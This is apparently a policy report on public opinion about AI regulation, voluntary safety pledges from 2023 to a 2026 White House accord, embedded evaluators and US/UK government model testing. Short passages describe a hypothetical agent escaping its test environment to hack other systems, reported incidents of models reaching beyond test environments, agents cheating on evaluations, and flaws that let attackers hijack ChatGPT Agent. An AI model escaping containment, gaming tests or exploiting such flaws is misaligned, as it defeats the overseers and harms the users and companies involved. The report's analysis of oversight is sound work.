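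Democrats' support for AI rules does not appear to have fallen as they lost confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI. Between 2024 and 2026, when the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, the share of Democrats who doubted that ability rose from 54% to 74%, while the share of Republicans who doubted it fell from 70% to 61%. In the AI Policy Institute's surveys, 74% of Democrats preferred mandatory standards to no regulation in January 2025, and 82% did in June 2026. The standards option differed between the two surveys, so the rise may not be real. Confidence in the government seems to depend heavily on who is in office, while support for rules seems to depend on it much less.

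Some of the distrust may be a complaint that the government does too little. CBS News (2026) polled 2,064 adults with YouGov from 13 to 15 May, and two-thirds thought that government policy certainly or probably would not ensure the appropriate use of AI. Someone who wants strict rules but expects none would give this answer, as would someone who thinks officials can't write good rules. The poll result does not separate these two groups, although they would vote differently on a bill.

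The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center asked 1,320 adults about the government's record on regulating AI in the second of two survey waves, from 16 June to 19 July 2026. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 68% said the government had done too little, 22% about the right amount and 8% too much. Democrats were much more likely than Republicans to answer "too little", by 80% to 58%. The AI Policy Institute found partisan gaps of only two to six points on its main safety measures and called the differences "negligible". A question about the government's record invites people to judge the administration in a way that a question about an off switch does not, so Republicans are probably closer to Democrats on particular safety rules than on whether a Republican administration has neglected them.

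Neither party has much of an advantage on AI. Labow reports that 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more to handle it, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. Only 31% approved of President Trump's handling of AI.

Despite distrust of Washington, 52% of people told Annenberg in February and March that the federal government should take the lead on regulating AI, while 15% chose state governments and 33% were not sure. But only 16% of voters in the AI Policy Institute's survey would bar states from regulating AI. Half would let states do so until Congress passes a law, and another 20% would let them set their own rules indefinitely.

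### Trust in Britain and the European Union

Americans were the least likely of people in 30 countries to trust their own government to regulate AI responsibly, according to an Ipsos survey reported in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. In the United States, 31% did, compared with an average of 54% across all the countries and a high of 81% in Singapore. Ipsos surveyed 23,216 adults between 21 March and 4 April 2025.

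Britain was not far above the United States, at 39%. Within the European Union, the shares ranged from 33% in Hungary to 61% in Poland, with France at 42%, Germany at 49%, Italy at 50% and Spain at 55%. Trust is therefore low in some European countries too, and it varies too much across Europe for a single comparison with the United States.

The American figure also depends on the wording. In a separate Pew survey of 25 countries in spring 2025, 44% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI "effectively" and 47% did not. Trust was 13 points higher than Ipsos found at around the same time. Almost as many Americans, 43%, trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively. Across the 25 countries, a median of 53% trusted the EU to do so, 37% trusted the United States and 27% trusted China. Trust in the EU was among the highest in Germany and the Netherlands and among the lowest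 in Greece and Italy.

Ipsos also found that 79% of respondents across 30 countries agreed that products and services using AI should have to disclose it. Disclosure is a mild requirement, though, so this result doesn't show whether people in Britain or Germany would want a government to block the release of a frontier model.

### Whether the support is shallow

One reason to doubt these majorities is that many respondents may not have thought about AI regulation before being polled. In 2025 the Civic Health and Institutions Project, an American survey project known as CHIP50, asked people in all 50 states whether federal regulation of AI would go too far or not far enough. Stanford HAI reports that 41% said not far enough and 27% said too far, but about a third chose "not sure". Concern about too little regulation still exceeded concern about too much in every state, but with so many people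 undecided, the 41% is far below Quinnipiac's 86%.

A third of Annenberg's respondents could not say whether the federal government or the states should lead, but only 1% were unsure whether the government had done enough. Unless Annenberg made "not sure" easier to choose on the first question, most people seem to have a view on whether they want more regulation but a much weaker one on how to organise it.

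The second Annenberg wave shows whether opinion lasts. Of the 1,330 people Annenberg interviewed in February and March, 1,241 answered again in June and July. The share saying "too little" went from 65% to 68%, but the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 2.1 points to a rise of 7.2, so the difference could easily be chance. A steady majority doesn't prove that people have settled opinions, because the same wording could sway people who make up their answers on the spot the same way twice. Annenberg therefore checked how consistently individuals answered some other questions. For AI's expected effect on the country, the correlation between the two waves was 0.64, where 1 would mean people kept exactly the same relative positions and 0 would mean their first answers didn't help predict their second. This suggests that many people have a real leaning, though a fair number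 change their answers somewhat within it.

The support extends to people who use AI often. In the same survey, 63% of heavy users said the government had done too little, compared with 71% of people who had not used AI in the past month. Navigator Research found that 62% of frequent users wanted more regulation, as did 57% of people who said they love the technology.

The largest majorities deserve the most suspicion. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 86% agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch, and 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. People tend to agree with statements pollsters read to them, and these came without an opposing argument. The institute also did not specify what an off switch would be. It could mean cutting the power to a data centre or withdrawing customers' access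 to a model, and a law would have to specify which, who could order it and who would pay for it.

### When pollsters name a cost

In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% supported the requirement "even if it slows down AI development." But in the AP-NORC poll at about the same time, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, so most of the public may see slower development as a second advantage. The Quinnipiac result may therefore not answer opponents of regulation, who can reasonably argue that people support rules only until they learn the drawbacks.

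The AI Policy Institute asked about formal review before release in two ways, which gives a slightly better test of whether support falls when people are offered an alternative. When review was the only proposal, 65% supported it and 19% opposed it. When people had to choose between review and a light-touch approach, 68% chose review and 20% chose the light-touch approach. The three-point difference in support is within the survey's margin of error of 4.2 points. However, the forced-choice question compared the review to the one for new drugs, which may have made it more attractive and hidden some loss of support.

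The argument that regulation would hand China the lead also seems to have limited force with the public. About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China, the Los Angeles Times reports. However, respondents rated each aim separately, so they did not have to choose between them.

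People favor AI's benefits over regulation when those benefits are concrete. In a survey by Ipsos and Google that Stanford HAI reports, 58% of people across the countries covered thought it more important to advance science, medicine and other fields through AI, while 41% thought it more important to protect affected industries through regulation. The split was 53% to 44% in the United States and 54% to 46% in Britain, and much wider in Germany (63% to 37%) and France (65% to 35%). Google, which develops AI, helped conduct the survey, and the question presented regulation as a way to protect industries rather than to prevent catastrophe. Even so, the result suggests that majority support for safety standards in the abstract could shrink if people believed the standards would delay a cancer treatment.

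Pollsters have mostly tested whether people support rules that would burden companies or the country. A harder test would be to ask about rules that raise respondents' own monthly bills or take away a chatbot they use at work.

### How much AI matters at the ballot box

Even firm support has little effect if it never affects how people vote. Navigator Research asked Americans to pick the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on. The share who picked AI rose from 7% in December 2025 to 11% in August, 16% in September and 21% in October 2026, about level with crime and taxes. Inflation and the cost of living were at 61%, and jobs and the economy at 44%.

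The midterm elections of November 2026 gave another measure of public opinion, though mostly about data centres, which house the computers that run AI. In October, only 3% of voters told NBC News that AI data centres were the most important issue facing the country, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026). In NBC's exit poll, 23% called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor, according to Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. The two results are compatible because a voter can have only one most important issue but any number of major factors.

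Other issues clearly mattered more to voters. Boston 25 News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that most of the about 80,000 voters in the AP Voter Poll considered the economy or the state of democracy the top issue. CBS News (2026) reports that majorities of young voters, Latinos and women in its exit poll said the cost of living was crucial to their vote. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) adds that most Republicans opposed a data centre in their area but still mostly voted for Republican candidates. Strong views on an issue do not necessarily change how people vote.

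Reason argues that data centres mattered more than such rankings suggest, because anger about them feeds into anger about electricity prices and the cost of living. The magazine acknowledges that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who did not. It suggests this happened because candidates of both parties had turned against data centres, which left voters less to choose between. That explanation is plausible, but it makes the magazine's argument hard to disprove. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, reports that political groups favouring AI also struggled to turn their spending into victories.

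Voters were much clearer when data centres were on the ballot. Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* reports 41 local measures in ten states to restrict them, with the industry winning only one. Reason counts two industry wins, and some results were still provisional. Votes like these are better evidence of commitment than poll answers because they can produce bans and moratoriums.

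Local opposition to data centres is weak evidence of what the public wants from safety rules for AI models. People can oppose a nearby data centre because of power bills, noise or water use, and a town can block one even if nobody there has a view on who should test the models inside. Annenberg's two survey waves suggest that attitudes to data centres and to AI regulation can move separately. Between the spring and the summer, opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49% to 61%, well beyond what chance would explain, while the share wanting the government to do more about AI barely changed.

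The two attitudes do overlap. When the AI Policy Institute asked voters to choose between banning local data centres and allowing them with no AI-specific rules, the ban won by 57% to 21%. When the alternative was a data centre subject to safety, security and transparency rules, support for the ban fell to 38%, and 47% chose the regulated data centre. The institute concludes that voters mainly object to data centres without rules. But its regulated option also promised job protections such as retraining, so some of the 19-point drop may have come from people worried about work rather than about what the models could do.

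## Voluntary pledges, from 2023 to the White House accord of 2026

Although polls suggest that most American voters want mandatory government review of AI models, the federal government has often relied on voluntary pledges. Developers have made three large ones: to the White House in 2023, at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and to the White House again in September 2026. None carries a legal penalty. They differ in what the companies promised, whether there was a deadline, and how easily an outsider can tell whether a company kept its word.

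### Eight promises and no way to check them

Seven companies made the first pledge in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more joined in September, among them Nvidia, IBM and Cohere, and Apple followed in July 2024. As Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, set out, the signatories made eight promises:

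- to have their own staff and outsiders attack their models in search of dangerous behaviour, which is known as red-teaming
- to share information about risks with other companies and with governments
- to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft
- to reward outsiders who find and report flaws
- to help people recognise AI-generated sound and images
- to publish what their models can and cannot do
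- to research risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy
- to help solve society's greatest problems

The pledge had no deadline. Companies intended to keep the promises until regulation covered the same issues, and the White House created no mechanism for monitoring compliance. The pledge originally covered only models more powerful overall than any then released, so a company that trailed the leaders could sign in July 2023 and have no obligations until it overtook them. In September the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the company's own best.

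Wang and colleagues divided the pledge into 30 indicators, each an excerpt that a company either met or did not. They searched documents the companies had published by the end of 2024 and gave a point for each indicator with enough evidence. Two researchers independently scored each of the 16 companies. They agreed on 363 of the 480 judgments, and the whole team settled the rest. Some of the disagreement came from vague wording in the pledge, such as the promise to "commit generally" to protecting children.

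The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). Apple, the last to sign, scored lowest with 13%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government, because both had agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute direct access to their models.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights. The paper's abstract gives an average score of 17% for this promise, while its results section gives 22.9%. The higher figure is impossible because eleven companies scored zero and none met all three indicators, so the other five could have earned at most 10 of the 48 points, or 20.8%.

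A zero in this study doesn't prove that a company broke its promise. Only the promise on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and they have good reasons to keep quiet about security measures. High scores also need caution, because the evidence came from the companies. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child exploitation there. The 53% is best read as the share of the pledge that the public could confirm from company documents. That is low for promises that companies made in public to win public trust. The score also doesn't show how much companies would have done without the pledge. For example, all 16 reported their models' capabilities, which they also do to advertise.

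The six best scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The members averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%. The forum publishes technical reports partly to help companies keep voluntary commitments, so membership may well help. But the comparison overstates the benefit of membership, since one of the 30 points was for taking part in a body that shares information about risks, and joining the forum was the main way to earn it. Most of its members are also the kind of company the pledge was written for, whereas promises about model weights make little sense for a firm that largely uses other companies' models.

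### A deadline at Seoul

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul. The 16 original signatories came from a wider range of countries than the companies that signed the White House commitments in 2023. They included Samsung and Naver of South Korea, Mistral of France, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu of China. Elon Musk's xAI, which had not signed the White House commitments, also joined.

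AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the full text, which lists the subjects of all eight White House promises as current best practice. The text adds a promise that anybody can check, which is that each company would publish a safety framework (another name for a safety protocol) before the next summit, in France. In the framework, the company would set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable and explain how it would keep its models below them. The signatories promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard could do that.

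This is much more demanding than anything in the 2023 pledge, but companies kept a good deal of discretion. They would set their thresholds with advice from their home governments "as appropriate", and they had to explain how, "if at all", outsiders helped assess their models. They could also withhold commercially sensitive details if disclosure would do disproportionate harm.

The deadline for publishing a safety framework was 10 February 2025, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports that by December 2025 the list of signatories had grown to 20, and twelve of them had published a framework. Ten of those twelve were among the 16 companies that signed at Seoul. Four other Seoul signatories, Mistral, Zhipu,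 Inflection and the Technology Innovation Institute of Abu Dhabi, had published nothing that METR counted. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, places IBM and Samsung in between, because IBM had only summarised its existing practices and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Others were late, including Nvidia, which joined after Seoul and was still on METR's list of companies without a framework in March 2025.

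Ten out of 16 companies is a fair result for a promise that nobody could enforce, and the ten include all the developers of the best-known American models. But the count shows only that the documents exist. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the contents of all twelve frameworks against criteria that draw on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

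Those industries have had decades of practice, so low marks were to be expected. But a company that adopted the best practices already in use among the twelve would score 54%. Even Anthropic was 20 points short of that, which makes it hard to blame the low scores entirely on the field's youth. Stelling and colleagues also found many of the commitments too vague for an outsider to predict what a company would decide, or to tell afterwards whether it had done what it promised. The Seoul text had asked for thresholds that people could check. Without them, the promise not to deploy a dangerous model depends on the company's own judgment of when a model is dangerous.

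### When a company takes a promise back

In February 2026 Anthropic, whose framework scored highest, rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors.

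A serious argument for such a condition is that if a developer stops alone, a less careful rival may take its place, and stopping would then make nobody safer. OpenAI also accepts a version of this argument in its Preparedness Framework's clause on rivals' releases.

If every leading developer adopted Anthropic's condition, at most one of them would have to pause, and in a close race none would. The condition is also hard to reconcile with the commitments Anthropic signed at Seoul. Signatories may change their approach if they publish their reasons, but their promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they cannot control has no exception for competition, though the commitments gave governments no means to object.

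Government rules can be withdrawn too. President Biden's executive order on AI bound federal agencies, but his successor rescinded it. The companies' 2023 commitments remained in place, as Wang and colleagues point out. A published pledge also lets readers see when a company retreats, as they could by comparing Anthropic's new policy with its old one. But the pledge carries no penalty for retreating beyond damage to the company's reputation.

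### The accord's four layers

President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed for their companies, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for his. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Both companies had signed voluntary pledges in 2023 and at Seoul.

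| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | White House accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 7 at first, later 16 | 16 at first, later 20 | 6 |
| Main promise | Eight practices, from red-teaming to public reporting | A published safety framework with risk thresholds | Four layers of controls and audits |
| Deadline | None | 10 February 2025 for the framework | None at signing |
| Part for outsiders | Red-teaming and reporting flaws | Company explains their part, if any | Auditor or evaluator checks the controls |
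| Promise to hold back a dangerous model | None | Yes, if safeguards cannot keep risks below the thresholds | None |
| Legal penalty | None | None | None |

The accord is one page long, not counting the signatures, and The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of it. The accord's four layers are easiest to follow through a hypothetical case in which an AI agent escapes its closed environment during a test and breaks into another company's computers. Three of the signatories had recently disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments.

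Internal controls come first. During training and deployment, the company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended. The accord names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats as areas to watch, and commits companies to ensuring that models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. In the example, these controls should stop the agent or at least raise an alarm.

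An internal team then checks the controls. If the alarm never sounded, this team should find out why and make sure someone repairs it. An outside auditor or evaluator also independently assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended". Finally, an independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the people who run the controls, the internal team and the outside assessor, and must ensure that the company fixes any problems they find.

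The accord addresses a weakness in self-regulation, which is that an engineer who finds that the monitoring doesn't work may report to a manager with a launch date to meet. It has an outsider look for the same fault, and the outsider can report it to directors. It is also the first of the three pledges to have outsiders check a company's controls, as distinct from attacking its models.

The phrase "operating as intended" limits the audit, however, because the company decides what its controls should do. An auditor could find that every control works as designed and that the design is far too weak for the model. None of the four layers requires the auditor to give an opinion on whether the model is safe to release.

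### What the accord leaves open

Each company chooses its own auditor. Business Standard notes that the accord doesn't set up a common, government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that it doesn't define who is qualified to assess, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore both keep the promise with assessments of very different rigour.

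Desai warns that an audit firm might agree to examine a narrow set of controls and issue a favourable report, which customers then mistake for an endorsement of the whole system. Or the auditor might have helped design the controls. She wants auditors to disclose commercial relationships before they start, use defined criteria, state what they left out and submit their work to independent review. She also suggests accreditation where appropriate. Schellman, the company she runs, sells accredited AI assurance, so accreditation would be good for its business. But the gaps she identifies are real, and there is plenty of precedent in financial auditing for her other proposals.

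Six companies looking for auditors at the same time may also struggle to find firms with the right expertise. Desai thinks an assessment needs people who know how models behave and how an attacker might misuse them, as well as people who have audited a large organisation's internal controls. The first group often lacks that auditing experience, and the second may know little about models.

The signatories will write the standards themselves, since they agreed to "meet regularly" to establish standards and best practices. The law firm Crowell & Moring warns in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) that such meetings may raise antitrust concerns, and that plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination among AI companies to "pace" development. A strict safety standard might have to limit how fast companies develop AI, but competition law makes it risky for rivals to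 agree on such a limit. The risk would probably be lower if the government took part in the meetings or wrote the standard itself.

The company still decides whether to release a model. The board committee must ensure that problems are fixed, but the accord does not require it to block a release until they are, and gives neither the auditor nor the government the power to block one. The accord is weaker in this respect than the Seoul commitments, in which companies promised to hold back a model they could not make safe. Reports go to the company's own directors, and the accord does not commit anyone to report incidents or the auditor's findings to the government or the public.

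The president called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". The signatories accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Crowell & Moring note that Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, a bill with many of the same principles, and that some states have already passed laws on audits.

### Evaluators inside the company

In a September essay, some weeks before the accord, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a more intrusive outside check, in which developers would bring evaluators into their companies to watch how they build and deploy models. OpenAI promised to do something similar. Unlike outsiders who test only a finished model, embedded evaluators could also observe training, question staff, and find out whether an alarming incident was a one-off or part of a pattern.

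Anthropic's first choice of evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, raised the question of independence that the accord leaves open. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic would pay Accenture directly, and that the two companies had been running a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess, a standard Accenture does not meet. Its staff may still do honest work, but a critical report could endanger a relationship worth far more to Accenture than the evaluation.

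METR's arrangement with Anthropic, which followed in October, looks much stronger. According to *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story carried by NDTV, six METR employees received company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They still have no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models.

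The rules on what outside reviewers can publish matter as much as their access. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. That fear has some basis, since a detail of how a company trains a model can be valuable to a rival and essential to judging the risk. In METR's case, Anthropic gave up any veto over findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can still demand narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly object to them without revealing the redacted material.

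Most evaluators will get less than this. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Narrow investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Middle | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator may challenge publicly |
| Highest | Close to an employee's | Similar to the middle tier |

In October METR was the only evaluator in the highest tier. SecureBio, a nonprofit concerned with biological risks, was in the lowest tier and was reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. After that review, Anthropic would consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish. Readers of a SecureBio report therefore have to bear in mind that Anthropic could have blocked its publication, whereas it could not block a METR report.

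UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic has compared METR's role to that of the inspectors whom bank regulators station permanently in the largest banks. The comparison fits METR's daily access but not its authority. A bank can't choose or dismiss its inspectors, and their regulator can issue orders, whereas Anthropic selected METR and gave it access voluntarily. METR's best leverage is its ability to go public, including about its own removal if that happened.

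Embedded evaluators may tell the public that a model is dangerous, but they have no say in whether the company goes on building it, so they don't replace the pledge to pause that Anthropic dropped in February. They can, however, provide better evidence. Wang and colleagues had to rely on what companies chose to publish about themselves, while a team with METR's access could establish whether a company does what its documents describe.

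### The first deadlines

On 4 October 2026, five days after the signing, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy on AI. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, would head it. The other leaders were Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, director of the federal personnel office. The Force had 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI.

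It held its first meeting in mid-October. Clayton told CNBC that the meeting had set out "a protocol and path" for implementing the accord. The conservative news site RedState reported in *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) that members also adopted a charter and asked the president's council of science advisers to study three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and technology with both civilian and military uses; and the control and accountability of models.

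On 3 December, officials from the Force met the six signatories, with SpaceX appearing for xAI, and the accord acquired dates. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, another Reuters story, gives them as follows:

- By 31 December 2026, each company forms its internal team, hires an external auditor and announces a process for putting internal controls in place.
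- By 31 January 2027, each company has minimum standards for its internal controls.
- Also by 31 January 2027, each company "will aim to" have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance with the accord.

The White House statement named no auditors, but it made the pledge much easier to check than the 2023 commitments ever were. By the new year, anyone can ask each of the six companies which auditors it has hired.

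Oddly, though, companies are to hire their auditors a month before they have to settle the minimum standards for the controls those auditors will assess. This order could make sense if the auditors help find the weaknesses that the standards should address. But Desai's warning would then apply, since the auditors would be assessing controls they had helped design. The board committees could also meet before the standards are complete, or on the same day, and would then have little to review.

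The Force will have just as little evidence, because its report is due about a day after the January deadline. It can record whether companies hired auditors and adopted standards, but it can hardly judge whether either made a difference. It could still recommend what the federal government should do if a company misses a date, which the accord does not address. Ferguson's agency has legal powers over companies, and by early October it had opened an industry-wide investigation of AI laboratories. That investigation is separate from the accord. A company that hired no auditor by 31 December would have broken its promise under the accord, but it would not have broken the law.

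## Government testing by agreement in the United States and Britain

Under the White House accord of September 2026, each company picks the outsider who checks its controls. The American and British governments also test frontier models themselves, and they started well before the accord. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) examine some models before release and others afterwards. No law requires developers to give either institute access, so both depend on voluntary agreements. The governments take part in only one of the five jobs, testing, while the company still writes its own protocol and decides when to release. A majority of likely voters in AIPI's June 2026 poll supported an arrangement much like this one.

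### Five developers and one small American office

The first American agreements date from 29 August 2024, when CAISI was still called the US AI Safety Institute. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. The institute announced separate memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Each set out how the institute would receive the company's major new models before and after their public release. The institute also planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, pointed out that neither memorandum is legally binding.

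CAISI later renegotiated both agreements. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*, it did so to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. CAISI has not announced which clauses changed, so outsiders cannot tell whether it gained or lost access.

On 5 May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that by then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models. This is about two a month since the first agreements. The five developers are good coverage of a small industry, though Meta, which signed the White House accord, is not among the companies in these announcements.

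NIST says one purpose of the agreements is "driving voluntary product improvements". Companies do not have to make these improvements, and a company can release a model even if CAISI tells it the model is dangerous.

### Britain's access since Bletchley

Britain asked for access earlier. In November 2023 it launched its institute and hosted an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, where several governments and leading developers agreed that governments should take part in testing frontier models before and after release. The agreement was not legally binding, and it did not specify what a company would share, how early, or with which country.

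Those gaps mattered by April 2024, when Politico reported that most of the leading developers had not let the institute test their models before release, and that only Google DeepMind had come close. Companies had some reason for caution, since an unreleased model is among a developer's most valuable secrets, and a company that shares it with one government can expect requests from others. The institute was also only six months old. Still, developers had made the promise at an international summit, and they faced no legal penalty for failing to keep it.

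Access improved later that year, when the British and American institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1. The British government later made more formal agreements, signing memoranda with Anthropic in February 2025, OpenAI in July and Google DeepMind in December.

The first two memoranda cover the use of the company's models in public services as well as testing, and OpenAI's also covers possible investment in British data centres. The same government therefore wants to test a developer's models for faults, buy them, and attract the developer's investment. These aims can coexist, but a minister who hopes to announce a developer's new data centre has little reason to welcome a public dispute over that developer's latest model.

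### How a pre-deployment test runs

A developer planning to release a model in a month might first give the institute's testers remote access to a nearly finished version. NIST says developers often also provide versions with reduced or no safeguards.

Testers need the less protected version to see what the model can do, and the public release version to check whether its safeguards can be bypassed. It also helps to tell testers how the safeguards work, because they have much less time to figure this out than a determined attacker, who may have months.

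Testers next measure the model's abilities in a few areas. CAISI, which took the name CAISSI in autumn 2026, concentrates on "demonstrable risks". NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. The tests include expert questions and practical tasks, such as breaking into a simulated network. Outside companies supply some of the material. In October 2026 the AI company Scale published DualChem, a set of tests to help government agencies judge a model's risk in chemistry. It was Scale's first benchmark from a partnership with CAISI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

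A test score is hard to interpret alone, since a model that solves 60% of a set of chemistry problems might be no more useful to a poisoner than a textbook. Testers therefore compare the new model with earlier ones and, where they can, with human experts. If the previous model solved 58% of the same problems, the new one probably adds little risk in that area, but if the previous model solved only 20%, the developer has a reason to recheck the safeguards.

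AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, are harder to test. In AP's November 2026 story *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on agent evaluations, gave the example of booking a flight. A tester who checks only whether the agent booked the right flight can miss a serious mistake it made along the way. An agent can also get a good score by cheating, which CAISI has written about on its research blog. Testers therefore have to examine the whole record of what an agent did, which takes far longer than marking answers.

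The developer receives the test results, and experts elsewhere in government may receive them too. The public may later see a summary, or nothing. CAISI's agreements set no publicly known minimum testing period. In their 2024 reports on joint tests, the institutes warned that their time had been limited and their findings were preliminary. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that President Trump's executive order of June 2026 provides for up to 30 days of voluntary government access to certain models, while a bill from November would allow a compulsory 30-day review that could be extended by another 30 days.

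The law does not require the developer to act on the test results. It can fix a flaw, delay the release, restrict who gets the model, or ignore the finding. Most developers would probably rather fix a serious flaw than explain later why they knew about it and left it alone. That incentive is weaker when the problem has no easy fix, such as when the model is too capable.

### The TRAINS taskforce and secret tests

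CAISI is part of a measurement institute, and its small staff cannot judge every danger, so it convenes the TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) taskforce. The taskforce, set up in November 2024, brings together experts from several parts of government, including the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security. Members may take part in evaluations and regularly give feedback. The Energy Department, for instance, runs the American nuclear weapons laboratories, so its scientists can tell whether an answer about weapons physics would really help someone.

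CAISI's agreements also support testing in classified environments. Some tests can hardly be run anywhere else, because the questions themselves would reveal secrets. For example, a list of questions about what a bomb-maker most needs to know would help a bomb-maker even without the answers. CAISI's remit is to lead unclassified evaluations, so agencies with more experience of secret work presumably lead the classified ones. The June 2026 order created a separate classified review for models with strong cyber abilities.

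Secrecy makes it harder to act on the results. Unless a company has staff with security clearances, officials might be able to tell it only that its model gives out too much information about a subject, not which answers were correct. Engineers would then have to block the whole subject, including harmless questions from students, or guess which answers are dangerous. Secrecy also prevents journalists and academics from checking the finding.

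Governments' access to secret information is probably the best reason for them to test models themselves. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman who wants compulsory reviews, argues that private testing organisations lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace the government. He is plainly right about clearances for work on nuclear weapons, and probably right for some biological and cyber threats. His argument is much weaker for ordinary failures, such as an agent deleting a customer's files, which a private tester can study as well as a government can.

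### Flaws in ChatGPT Agent

The two institutes' work on ChatGPT Agent in 2025 is a good example of what developers gain from these agreements. ChatGPT Agent is an OpenAI product that can browse the web and use a computer on a person's behalf. OpenAI released it that July and described the tests in September. CAISI looked for ways to attack the product and its users, while UK AISI tested the safeguards against biological misuse.

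CAISI had early access to learn how the product worked, and later found two previously unknown security flaws. In some circumstances, an attacker could have used them to take control of the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. CAISI's demonstration attack worked about half the time. OpenAI reported that it fixed the flaws within one business day.

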